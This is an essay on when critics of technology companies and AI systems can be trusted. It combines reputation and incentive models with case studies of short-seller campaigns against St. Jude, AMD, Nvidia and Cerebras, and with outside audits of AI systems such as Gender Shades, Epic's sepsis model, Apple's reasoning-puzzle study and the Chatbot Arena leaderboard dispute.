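Suppose a critic's information is right 80% of the time, an opportunist reverses it half the time, and readers are 60% confident that the critic is honest. They should then believe a report with 68% confidence. If it turns out to be wrong, their confidence in the critic's honesty drops to 37.5%, and they should believe the next report with 61% confidence. If that report is also wrong, they should believe the following one with 56% confidence. If the information were always right (*p* = 1), the first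 wrong report would reveal that the critic was an opportunist.

These figures assume the opportunist's behavior is fixed. In the full model, the opportunist chooses when to lie. Stephen Morris (1997) describes it as sometimes telling the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lying to exploit it. A good record is therefore evidence of accuracy, but it also makes a later distortion profitable.

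The result holds only if readers think the critic may be the honest type, who always tells the truth, and if they eventually learn whether each report was right. Morris doubts that even well-meaning advisers always tell the truth. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist, but whose honest advice on one policy matches what racists recommend. Giving that advice would make her less credible on everything else, so she may distort it. An academic whose tests clear a developer of some charge could be in the same position, particularly if colleagues already suspect researchers of being too close to the industry.

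Gelsomini, in *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders*, drops the assumption that some investors are always honest. In the model, investors trade too little to move the price, and their honesty depends on how much they care about future profits. Those who care little would mislead the market whenever they could, so the market ignores them. Among those who care moderately, the ones who seldom have inside knowledge are more likely to bluff when they know nothing. This is a reason to be more cautious about an AI critic who publishes every week on whatever model is in the news.

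### A condition for when exaggeration pays

A simple condition captures much of this. Exaggeration pays when

*G* > *c* × *L*

where *G* is the extra gain from exaggerating instead of giving an accurate account, *c* is the chance that somebody catches the exaggeration, and *L* is the loss if they do. It assumes a critic who knows that it is exaggerating, has no scruples about it and cares only about the average outcome.

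Take a critic who could gain an extra 70 (in thousands of dollars, say) and would lose 200 if caught:

| Critic | Extra gain | Chance of being caught | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 70 | 0.9 | 200 | 180 | −110 |
| Pseudonymous | 70 | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | +50 |
| Named, but the loss comes years later and the critic counts it at a quarter | 70 | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | +25 |

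With a loss of 200, the critic breaks even at a 35% chance of being caught. The table also uses 200 for the pseudonymous critic, which is probably too high, because someone who can drop one pen name and start again under another has far less to lose. Mitts explains the price reversals after pseudonymous articles this way.

The condition also shows why even the named critic can't always be trusted. The expected loss is 180 for any report, but the gain varies. A critic who stands to gain 250 from an unusually tempting target does better by exaggerating. A better reputation raises both the gain and the expected loss, because readers react more strongly to the report and the critic has more to lose.

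Only losses that follow from exaggerating belong in *L*. Brendel and Ryans list two legal ones for short sellers in the United States. A false report can amount to securities fraud under the SEC's rule 10b-5. The target can also sue for defamation, but must prove that the critic negligently or maliciously made a false statement of fact to others and that it caused damage. They add that a company may also sue over an accurate report as a bluff, hoping that the short seller will withdraw it rather than pay lawyers. Legal costs that fall equally on accurate and exaggerated reports reduce the number of reports without favouring accuracy, and the critics who can't afford a lawyer are likely to give up first.

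### What a costly position tells the reader

A critic can show confidence by taking a risk that would be foolish for someone who doubted the claim. Suppose a fund shorts $10 million of shares for a year at a borrowing fee of 20%, or $2 million. If its allegation is right, the price falls 30% and the fund makes $1 million after the fee. If it is wrong, the price rises 5% and the fund loses $2.5 million. A fund that is 90% sure of its allegation expects to make $650,000, while one that is 50% sure expects to lose $750,000. The fund must be at least about 71% sure to expect a profit, so a reader who sees it hold the position can infer that it is roughly that confident or more. The same reasoning underlies Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas's finding that heavy, expensive short selling before a fraud allegation is associated with worse results for the target.

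The inference fails if the fund covers its short position within hours. The fund then pays about $5,500 for a day's borrowing. If the price drops 7% on publication, the fund makes nearly $700,000 whether or not the report is right. A reader can infer only that the fund expected other people to believe the report.

Early exits seem common among some hedge funds. Chen (2023), in *See it, Say it, Shorted*, used daily data on short positions in the European Union and found two groups of funds. The funds that announce campaigns are typically small and young, and they take their profits quickly. Larger funds enter when the report comes out and keep adding to their positions after the announcers have left.

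That seems to conflict with the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of Ahn and colleagues' work, which reports no systematic evidence of rapid covering after fraud allegations. The difference may come from the samples, or from the fact that Ahn and colleagues looked at stock lending. If larger funds borrow shares just as the announcer returns the shares it borrowed, total lending may barely change, and the announcer's exit would be hard to see.

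A short seller that closes its position soon after publishing may still be honest. Kovbasyuk and Pagano (2014), in *Advertising Arbitrage*, show that an investor that can't hold a position for long gains by publicising what it knows, because the price then reaches the right level sooner. A small fund with an accurate report therefore has good reason to publish, take its profit and move on. Its exit does give readers one less reason to believe the report. They may regain some confidence from larger funds that take short positions after reading it, although those funds might only be betting that the price will keep falling.

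### How the condition applies to critics of AI models

Nobody has measured the gains, chances and losses for critics of AI models, so the entries below are judgements.

| Critic | Extra gain from exaggerating | Who would notice | Cost if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Customers who are choosing between two models | The target, quickly | Retaliation, a false-advertising suit, distrust among large buyers |
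| Guardrail vendor | Sales to worried users of any model | The target, if the vendor publishes its method | Usually some embarrassment |
| Campaign group | Donations and attention | The target, journalists, opposing groups | Access to legislators, but perhaps few supporters |
| Academic | A better journal, more citations | Other researchers, if they have the code and the model | Retraction and a damaged career, often years later |
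| Journalist | Readers and prizes | The target's press office, competing outlets | A correction, a libel suit, sometimes the job |
| Investor with a short position | Trading profit, possibly millions of dollars within days | The target, its other shareholders, regulators | Trading losses, fines, prison |

A rival developer has a strong motive to make a competitor's model look bad, but the competitor can rerun the test the same day and publish unflattering results about the rival's model in return. I therefore expect the results in such critiques to be accurate but unrepresentative.

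 The developer will run many comparisons and publish the ones that its own model wins.

The guardrail vendor, which sells filters that block harmful requests and answers, worries me more than the table suggests.

The vendor's customers buy because they fear chatbots in general, so competing vendors gain from the same alarm and have little reason to correct it. The vendor can also keep the attack secret because publishing it would help criminals. That may be a good reason, but it means only the target can check the claim, and readers will discount the target's denial. Since the vendor is unlikely to be caught and would lose little if it were, even a modest gain from exaggerating satisfies the condition.

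How much a campaign group loses by getting something wrong depends on its audience. A group that briefs legislators needs their staff to trust its figures, and one bad error can end that trust. If a group is funded by small donations, its supporters may forgive an exaggeration in a good cause, or never hear about it.

In principle, academics risk the most relative to what they gain, because other researchers can build a reputation by refuting a striking result. But someone has to want to refute it, and by the time they do, the author may already have the job that the paper helped to win. This is the case in the third row of the earlier table, where a large but distant loss fails to deter.

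A journalist's reputation depends on quoting people correctly and getting the facts of a story right, but usually not on whether the test being reported was sound. That test often comes from a vendor, academic or campaigner. A newspaper report of a vendor's finding therefore deserves about as much trust as the vendor, unless the newspaper had someone repeat the test.

Of the critics in the table, investors can make the most money and can make it fastest. They are also the only ones who can go to prison under securities law for lying.

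### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Critics have a reputational reason to be accurate only if readers find out who was right. Readers of short-seller research can get some idea from the target's share price after a year or so, but few AI developers have shares whose price depends mainly on their models. In the Benabou and Laroque example, readers who never learn the outcome stay 60% confident in the critic, however often the critic is wrong.

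Models also change after the test. If a developer fixes a fault without announcing it, an accurate critic looks mistaken to anyone who tries the attack a month later. A critic who exaggerated can also explain a failed attempt by saying that the developer must have fixed the problem.

The law also restrains critics of AI models less than it restrains short sellers. Rule 10b-5 covers deception connected with buying or selling securities, so it seldom applies to a vendor or campaigner who exaggerates a fault in a chatbot. Defamation law still applies, but it protects the target's reputation and doesn't help a hospital that bought an unnecessary filter because of the exaggeration. Mitts notes that many pseudonymous attacks on companies consist of murky opinions instead of factual claims, and that intent is hard to prove when the author is unknown. Both problems also arise with anonymous posts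 about AI.

Some harms never become public. A company that invents its revenue tends to run out of cash eventually, but a hiring system that marks down older applicants can do so indefinitely, because each applicant sees only a rejection. Evidence may never emerge to confirm an accurate critique of that system or refute a false one.

A good counterargument is that many claims about AI are much easier to check than claims about a company's accounts. An outsider needs a company's books or months of investigation to test an allegation that it has invented customers. But anyone with access to a chatbot can test a claim that a certain prompt breaks its rules 40% of the time by running the prompt 100 times, which costs a few dollars at most if the prompt is short. If the claim is right, the prompt should work about 30 to 50 times. If the real rate is 10%, it should work about 4 to 16 times, so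 100 runs are enough to tell the two rates apart.

When a critique is easy to check, an exaggeration is more likely to be caught. It also gains the critic very little if readers wait for somebody to repeat the test before they believe it. In that case, it hardly matters whether the critic signed the report or has anything to lose.

For this to work, the critic has to publish the prompt, the tested version has to remain available, and the fault has to show in the model's answers. Many important allegations don't meet those conditions. Running a chatbot 100 times won't reveal what its developer's staff knew before release, or how many people followed its bad medical advice.

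## When the critic of a technology had bet against its maker

Short sellers have sometimes attacked a product's engineering instead of its maker's accounts. Two such campaigns, against the heart device maker St. Jude Medical in 2016 and the chip maker AMD in 2018, are old enough to judge. In both cases the flaws were real, but the predictions of financial ruin were badly wrong. Two campaigns from 2026, against Nvidia and Cerebras, are closer to AI, but most of their claims are still unproven.

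### St. Jude Medical's heart devices

On 25 August 2016, Carson Block's firm, Muddy Waters, claimed that hackers could attack St. Jude's pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Becker's Hospital Review described two alleged attacks, one that made the implant malfunction and one that drained its battery. Muddy Waters said even low-level hackers could carry them out. Much of its criticism concerned Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that sends readings from the implant to the patient's doctor.

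The evidence came from MedSec, a security start-up that had spent 18 months testing devices from several makers, according to NetSec.News. MedSec thought St. Jude's devices were by far the worst and took its findings to Muddy Waters (Newmarker, 2016, *St. Jude Medical Could Have a Major Cybersecurity Problem*). A comparison like this could help a hospital choose between brands. Muddy Waters held back the technical details, however, so outsiders could see screenshots of the attacks but not repeat them.

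MedSec did not warn St. Jude first. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and that only publicity would make it act.

According to Anderson's *St. Jude Medical Faces New Allegations of Medical Device Vulnerabilities*, Muddy Waters shorted St. Jude Medical's shares after MedSec supplied details of the flaws. MedSec's fee rose as the share price fell, so the researchers also had a financial reason to make the flaws sound as bad as possible.

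St. Jude called the allegations "false and misleading", as Healthcare Innovation's *St. Jude Medical Responds to Poor Security Claims on its Cardiac Devices* (2016) reported, and sued both firms in September. By then, Pressman's *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (2016) had reported that University of Michigan researchers reviewed the evidence and concluded that it didn't prove the flaws existed, though they called the report inconclusive rather than false. They had produced the same error messages on a defibrillator that was working properly but wasn't connected to a heart.

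In October, Muddy Waters filed a 53-page report from Bishop Fox, a security firm it had hired for the lawsuit, according to TimesLIVE's *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart devices can be hacked* (2016). Bishop Fox found the claims "by and large, accurate", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart*. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who joined the team that tested the devices in Miami, calls the validation independent in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, and it was independent of MedSec's original work, although Muddy Waters paid for it.

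Better confirmation came in January 2017, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Homeland Security disclosed vulnerabilities in Merlin@home that could affect the implants. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that St. Jude released a patch for the greatest risks the same day. In August 2017, the FDA announced a firmware update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The agency warned that someone nearby with the right equipment could drain a pacemaker's battery or change its pacing.

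The Michigan researchers were therefore right that the screenshots proved little, but their finding did not refute MedSec's correct claim that the devices were insecure.

### AMD's processors

On 13 March 2018, CTS Labs, an Israeli security firm, announced 13 vulnerabilities in AMD's Ryzen and EPYC processors. According to TechTarget's *Researchers claim AMD flaws threaten Ryzen, EPYC chips*, the firm claimed that attackers could take over the secure processor, a separate part of the chip that protects sensitive data.

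CTS Labs published a 20-page paper that left out the details an attacker would need, as TechSpot reported. It told TechPowerUp that it had sent working exploit code to AMD and six other companies, including Microsoft and Dell. It had paid another security firm, Trail of Bits, to check the work, which publicly confirmed that the exploits worked. This check gave outsiders some reason to believe the claims without making the code available to criminals.

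CTS Labs gave AMD 24 hours' notice. The usual period is 90 days, and Tom's Hardware noted that Google had given chip makers about 200 days to deal with Meltdown and Spectre, two earlier families of processor flaws. CTS Labs argued that long notice lets a vendor decide when its customers learn of a danger. It preferred to tell the public immediately and withhold the technical details until a fix was ready.

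The firm's statement of its financial interest was much less clear. It told readers that "we may have, either directly or indirectly, an economic interest" in the companies' shares, SecurityWeek reported. Readers couldn't tell from this whether CTS Labs had a position, how large it was or who else might be trading. Viceroy Research, a short seller, then published its own report, which valued AMD's shares at $0.00. Viceroy said an anonymous source had sent it the CTS Labs paper.

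AMD first replied that it had never heard of CTS Labs and found it unusual for a security firm to go to the press so quickly, according to AnandTech's *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice*. A week later it published an assessment accepting that the flaws were real. AMD told eWEEK that it could address them all with firmware updates, which it planned to release within weeks and did not expect to slow the chips down. It also pointed out that an attacker would already need administrative control of the computer.

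CTS Labs replied that AMD was playing down the problem. CTS Labs expected some fixes to take months and thought the flaws could let an attack on one machine spread to a whole network.

CTS Labs was more accurate than AMD about how long the fixes would take. In early May, AMD said that patches for its server chips were still in final testing with its partners. But AMD better judged the danger to ordinary users, because an attacker with administrative control can already read their files and install software. The flaws were more serious for data centres, where malware hidden in the secure processor could survive a wipe of the machine.

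### Nvidia's sales to China

The first of the 2026 campaigns concerned Nvidia's sales and its chief executive's conduct, not the behaviour of an AI model. On 13 May, Culper Research (2026) claimed that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in its 2026 financial year. Nvidia had said that its Chinese business fell to zero after the United States restricted exports in April 2025. According to Culper, some of the chips were smuggled into China and others served Chinese customers through companies in Southeast Asia.

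The main example was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Culper called Nvidia's largest chip buyer in Southeast Asia. Culper alleged that the Chinese technology group Alibaba had secretly financed it. Culper found Malaysian and Singaporean filings showing that a Megaspeed subsidiary had pledged its whole business as collateral to a company owned by Alibaba. Megaspeed's balance sheet had also grown from $33 million to $3.0 billion in a year, mostly through deposits from an unnamed source. The filings make Alibaba's involvement plausible, but the claim that it supplied those deposits is an inference.

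The evidence that chips were diverted was weaker. One anonymous source suggested that Megaspeed had put "dummy servers" in a data centre and sent the real hardware elsewhere. Culper also described an "uncomfortably close relationship" between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him.

Nvidia already knew about the suspicions, whatever private notice it had. According to Hong's *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* (2026), *The New York Times* reported an investigation into Megaspeed in October 2025, and Jensen Huang said the next month that Nvidia had found no diversion. Four days before Culper published, Bloomberg Government's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) described similar suspicions about a different company. Nvidia also had no product flaw to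 patch, so delaying publication would not have protected its customers.

Culper Research wrote "We are short Nvidia" and warned readers that it would probably trade immediately after publication and might not tell them when its position changed. The warning doesn't give the size of the position.

Six months later the relationship became a scandal. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang admitted being "unfaithful" to his wife and resigned days later, on 12 November. Culper had not established a romantic relationship, as Hong points out. The claims now stand as follows:

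| Claim | Standing in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jensen Huang was close to Alice Huang | He admitted having been unfaithful; Nvidia was investigating the relationship |
| Alice Huang spied for China | US authorities reportedly suspect it; unproven |
| A Megaspeed subsidiary pledged its business to an Alibaba company | Documented, according to Culper, in company filings |
| Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed | Alleged; inferred from filings |
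| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Alleged; Culper said US and Singaporean authorities were investigating the company |
| China drove over 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue | Culper's estimate; contradicts Nvidia's account |

The resignation is poor evidence for the claim about revenue, because it came the day after *The New York Times* reported that the chief executive had had a second affair, this time with a senior member of his staff. The Associated Press said it had not been able to verify the reports itself. Appel and Fos might still have recorded the campaign as a success, since they counted the dismissal of Adeptus's chief executive as part of the confirmation in that case.

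Others have taken the China allegations seriously without confirming them. A June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites Culper's report in its questions about export compliance. In September C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, described Megaspeed's ownership as opaque and said its ultimate owners "may have" ties to China. C4ADS's account supports further investigation but doesn't show that Alibaba financed Megaspeed.

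The share price doesn't settle the matter either. According to Hong, Nvidia's shares were 27.9% below their May peak by 15 November, but CBS News' *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties* (2026) reported that they had lost $450 billion in value in two days after the news of the affair. Culper may have closed its short position long before that.

### Cerebras's chips

Culper made an engineering claim in its next campaign. Cerebras builds each AI processor from a whole silicon wafer, so it is far larger than an ordinary chip. Materials expand by different amounts as they heat up, and over such a large area the strain can damage the connections. Cerebras says it has solved this problem.

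On 28 October 2026 Culper alleged that Cerebras's processors wear out in about two years. ServerNews' *Culper Research* (2026) gives Culper's range as 1.4 to 2.3 years, compared with the three to five years in Cerebras's listing documents. Culper claimed that the processors perform useless calculations when idle to keep from cooling down, and that this shortens their lives. It put idle power at 70% of the peak for the CS-2 and 80% for its successor, the CS-3. Its evidence included user complaints about early failures and an account from a Cerebras employee, who said that an outside supplier makes the connector material Cerebras had claimed it invented.

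Culper also questioned Cerebras's accounts. The company had raised the assumed life of its data centre equipment from 1.5–3 years to 3–5 years between early drafts and the final listing documents, according to Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman's *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Investigation* (2026). A company spreads the cost of equipment over its assumed life, so equipment that cost $120 million reduces profit by $60 million a year if it is assumed to last two years, but by $30 million a year if it is assumed to last four.

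Advance notice would have done little for customers here either, since no quick patch can repair a worn-out wafer. Culper disclosed its short position the day it published its report, according to EconoTimes' *Culper Research Discloses Short Position in Cerebras Systems* (2026).

Cerebras had already answered the engineering question in June, when its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told investors that problems with heat expansion, power and cooling were "solved years ago", according to Levi & Korsinsky's *CBRS Shareholder Investigation* (2026). The same notice reports that the money Cerebras set aside for warranty claims rose from about $538,000 in 2022 to $3.6 million in 2023. Revenue roughly tripled in that time, so the provision about doubled relative to revenue. That could reflect failing hardware, more generous warranties or more cautious accounting.

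Both notices come from law firms looking for shareholders to represent. The firms gain clients if investors believe Culper, so their "investigations" do not confirm its claims.

The shares fell 5.66% on the day and more than 14% over the week. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that they rose 17% two weeks later, after the company announced strong revenue and a deal with Microsoft. These results don't refute Culper, because customers can buy many processors before finding out how long they last. A customer could check the idle power with a meter in an afternoon, but checking the lifespan would take failure records from many machines. Cerebras and its largest customers are best placed to supply those records.

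Short sellers have also attacked companies that build AI models, though not always over what the models do. In 2023 Kerrisdale Capital accused C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, of accounting problems. AppLovin, an advertising company, had credited its AI for its growth, but in 2025 Culper alleged that the growth came from apps installed on people's phones without proper consent. Both companies denied the accusations.

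### How a real flaw can come with an exaggerated severity

A short seller profits only if investors think a flaw will be expensive, so it has more reason to exaggerate the consequences of a real flaw than to invent one. The St. Jude and AMD cases fit that pattern, but two famous cases can't show how common it is.

Muddy Waters predicted that St. Jude could lose up to half its revenue. The devices in question brought in nearly 46% of revenue, according to Fornell (2016), so the prediction implied that their sales would stop almost completely. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Muddy Waters expected the loss to last two years if there was a recall. The 2017 pacemaker update counted as a recall, but patients needed only a short clinic visit, not a new implant. Abbott Laboratories, which had agreed to buy St. Jude before the report came out, completed the $25 billion purchase anyway.

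Viceroy's valuation of AMD was even further off. It treated flaws that AMD could fix with firmware as if they would destroy the company.

The targets erred in the other direction, by denying too much. St. Jude called the whole report false and misleading, but regulators confirmed security flaws in its equipment less than five months later. A hospital that waited for the company to admit the problem would have acted too late, though believing Muddy Waters's financial forecast might have led it to expect its supplier to collapse.

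How serious a flaw is for someone using the technology usually depends on practical details beyond whether the flaw exists. Doctors needed to know how close an attacker had to be to the pacemakers and whether the fix required surgery. People managing computers with AMD's chips needed to know that an attacker had to have administrative control already. They couldn't learn any of this from the critics' share price forecasts.

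### Whether publishing before a fix harmed users

St. Jude's patients waited about four and a half months for the transmitter patch and a year for the pacemaker update, while anyone could read that the devices were vulnerable. When the FDA announced the pacemaker update, it knew of no patient harmed by an attack. That is somewhat reassuring, but an attack might have been hard to recognise. St. Jude had recalled defibrillators in October 2016 because some batteries ran down early for reasons unrelated to hacking, so if a defibrillator failed, a doctor might not have suspected an attack.

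Fear of hacking could also have harmed patients. Someone who unplugged the bedside transmitter would have been safer from hackers, but their doctor might have missed a dangerous heart rhythm. TimesLIVE reported that the FDA told patients to keep using the devices. Nobody seems to have measured how many stopped using them.

AMD's customers faced less risk from early publication because an attacker needed administrative control and would have had to work out the technical details the paper left out. But attackers could still learn from it which parts of the chip to examine, weeks before users could install a fix.

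Bone's reason for not reporting privately to St. Jude looks stronger in hindsight. In an April 2017 warning letter to Abbott, the FDA found that St. Jude had not properly dealt with the results of an outside security assessment from 2014. St. Jude might also have failed to deal properly with a private report from MedSec.

MedSec could have reported the flaw to the FDA instead and waited, but Muddy Waters would then have had to pay to keep its short position open for months, or risk missing the fall in price. The shares would probably have fallen less if St. Jude had announced the flaw and the fix together. Bone may have been sincere, but the fund would have had the same reason to publish early even if St. Jude's security record had been excellent.

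## What became of well-known outside critiques of AI systems

Other researchers or the targets themselves have tested or answered the eight critiques below. In most cases, the critic had found something real but overstated its size or drawn too broad a conclusion from it.

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how such critiques fare, and these eight aren't a representative sample, because a critique usually becomes famous by making a striking claim or starting a quarrel. They do show that a critic can get a fact wrong, design a bad test, misinterpret a sound result, or exaggerate how much the result matters, which is an error of severity.

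### Faults that a second test confirmed

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They sent 1,270 pictures of African and European members of parliament to systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% to 34.7%. Their error rates for lighter-skinned men were at most 0.8%.

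Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student who had founded a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, so the study could help both her career and her cause. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so the Microsoft result was not strictly an outside critique.

IBM replied that it had a better version, which made errors on only about 3.5% of darker-skinned women in its own test. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then repeated the audit and added two companies:

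| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Repeat audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies originally targeted had improved, while the two new ones did about as badly as those three once had. Publicity probably caused some of the improvement, though five companies are too few to be sure. IBM's new version had an error rate nearly five times what IBM had reported.

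Amazon objected that the auditors had tested software that guesses gender, not the software that police use to identify people. Many people who cited the study did confuse the two, but the objection doesn't refute the result about guessing gender. In a separate 2019 test of identification software, NIST, the US standards agency, found that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

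Hospitals can check a medical prediction against what happened to the patient. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) did this at the University of Michigan for a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system came from Epic, which sells patient record software. It scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. At an alert threshold in Epic's recommended range, the system missed 67% of the sepsis patients, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

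Michigan was an Epic customer, but Epic had not hired it to do the testing. A customer has little to gain from underrating a product it has already bought.

Epic answered that the researchers had not tuned the system to their hospital. A later study of nine hospitals in a different network found scores of 55% to 73% on the same measure, so Michigan's result was not unusual. According to the health news site STAT, Epic overhauled the system in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Despite the system's poor accuracy, a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department found that patients received antibiotics sooner when staff could see its alerts.

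### Critics who ran the wrong test

In May 2024 researchers at Stanford published a study of AI tools for lawyers, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues). It measured how often the tools stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support the answer. The researchers tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of practical guides. Critics complained that lawyers look up cases with a different product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The researchers said Thomson Reuters had refused them access to it.

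The company then gave them access, and they ran the test again. Ask Practical Law AI and a rival tool from LexisNexis had each made such errors on about 17% of the 202 questions. Westlaw's tool made them on about 33%. The complaint about the test design was right, but correcting the design made the company's result worse.

Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Both figures could be correct, because the Stanford questions included deliberately awkward ones, such as some with a false premise. A law firm would need to know how many of its own questions are like that.

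Apple's researchers made a more embarrassing mistake in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Apple competes with the developers of these models, and in June 2025 many commentators thought it was losing, so it would have welcomed evidence that its rivals' models were overrated.

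The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

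Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. The researchers had only black-box access to most of the closed models, but they ran DeepSeek's on their own servers. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Close to that size, the models also began to write less working, although they were well short of their length limit. Telling them the solution method didn't help. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

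Lawsen (2025) replied to Apple's paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen credited most of the writing to Anthropic's Claude Opus, and Apple had tested another Claude model.

Its best objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The revised version of Apple's paper drops those cases and argues that the models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

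Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write out. At about 10 tokens (word fragments) per move, the full answers have these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |

Apple allowed up to 64,000 tokens, so length can't explain failure at eight disks. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment had put the limit at six or seven disks, but readers pointed out that it wrongly assumed the models wrote out the whole list again at every step.

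Lawsen's fallback argument was that the models chose to stop early. But a model that only stopped early would have left a correct, unfinished list of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40.

Later tests partly supported both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) removed the length problem by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but the model still failed at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) let a model make each move through a tool and see the result, and its performance collapsed just as early.

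On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible cases. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, the kind used in the three-pair puzzle on which Apple's defence relied. It struggled only with four or five pairs in a three-person boat. This shows that the weakness wasn't general, but not that Apple misreported its results, because Gemini was not among the models Apple had tested.

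The collapse may mean less than Apple suggested, because accuracy on whole puzzles can collapse even when a model gets no worse at any single move. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of the puzzle's size, would finish five disks without error 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time, and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts.

That description fits the Tower of Hanoi fairly well. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini had a low error rate throughout that puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, the errors clustered on a few hard steps. They write that such failures often come from mistakes in carrying out a plan rather than an inability to make one. The paper lists Apple as an author affiliation, so the company's commercial interest did not keep its name off a milder interpretation.

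If the models fail because of slips in execution, organising the work better should prevent the failures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the work into many small calls to a model and completes a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves. Apple's data on the puzzle were sound for the models it tested, but its suggestion of fundamental barriers has held up poorly because reasoning models have kept improving.

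### A real bias with an inflated size

Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, had submitted several models to Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site's operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into scores. Cohere's researchers noticed that the site seemed to show their model less often than bigger companies' models and began to investigate.

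The result was *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a paper with academic co-authors. It drew on about 2 million votes and 243 models. Some of the data consisted of results collected from the site, and some came from Cohere's access as a participant. The paper discloses that some of its authors had submitted models.

Its main claim was that LMArena let a few companies test many unreleased variants in private and then publish the score of only one. Meta had tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Scores based on a limited number of votes are partly luck, so the highest of 27 will usually be too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute the figure of 27, but it did dispute how much a company gains this way. The estimates differ widely:

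| Source | What it measured | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, simulation | Gain from choosing the best of 10 variants | about 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, experiment | Gap between two different variants of a model | 38 |
| Singh and colleagues, experiment | Gap between two identical copies | 17 |
| LMArena | Gain after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | about 11 |

Messing (2026) works for neither side, so his paper, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, is useful for settling the disagreement. He estimates that choosing the best of 27 adds about 10 points when a model has the number of votes typical at launch.

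The 100-point gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. The best of 10 random draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread themselves. The simulation also treated the variants as independent, but variants of one model tend to get the same questions right. In examples from *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

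However, the two sides were partly measuring different things. LMArena's 11 points are the gain from luck alone, while the simulation assumed that voters really did like some variants more than others. LMArena considers it good if a company finds its best model this way, but that holds only if the voters' favourite is also the best model for other purposes. Llama 4 is a reason to doubt this. Meta entered a version tuned for conversation, which reached second place, and the public version later ranked around 32nd.

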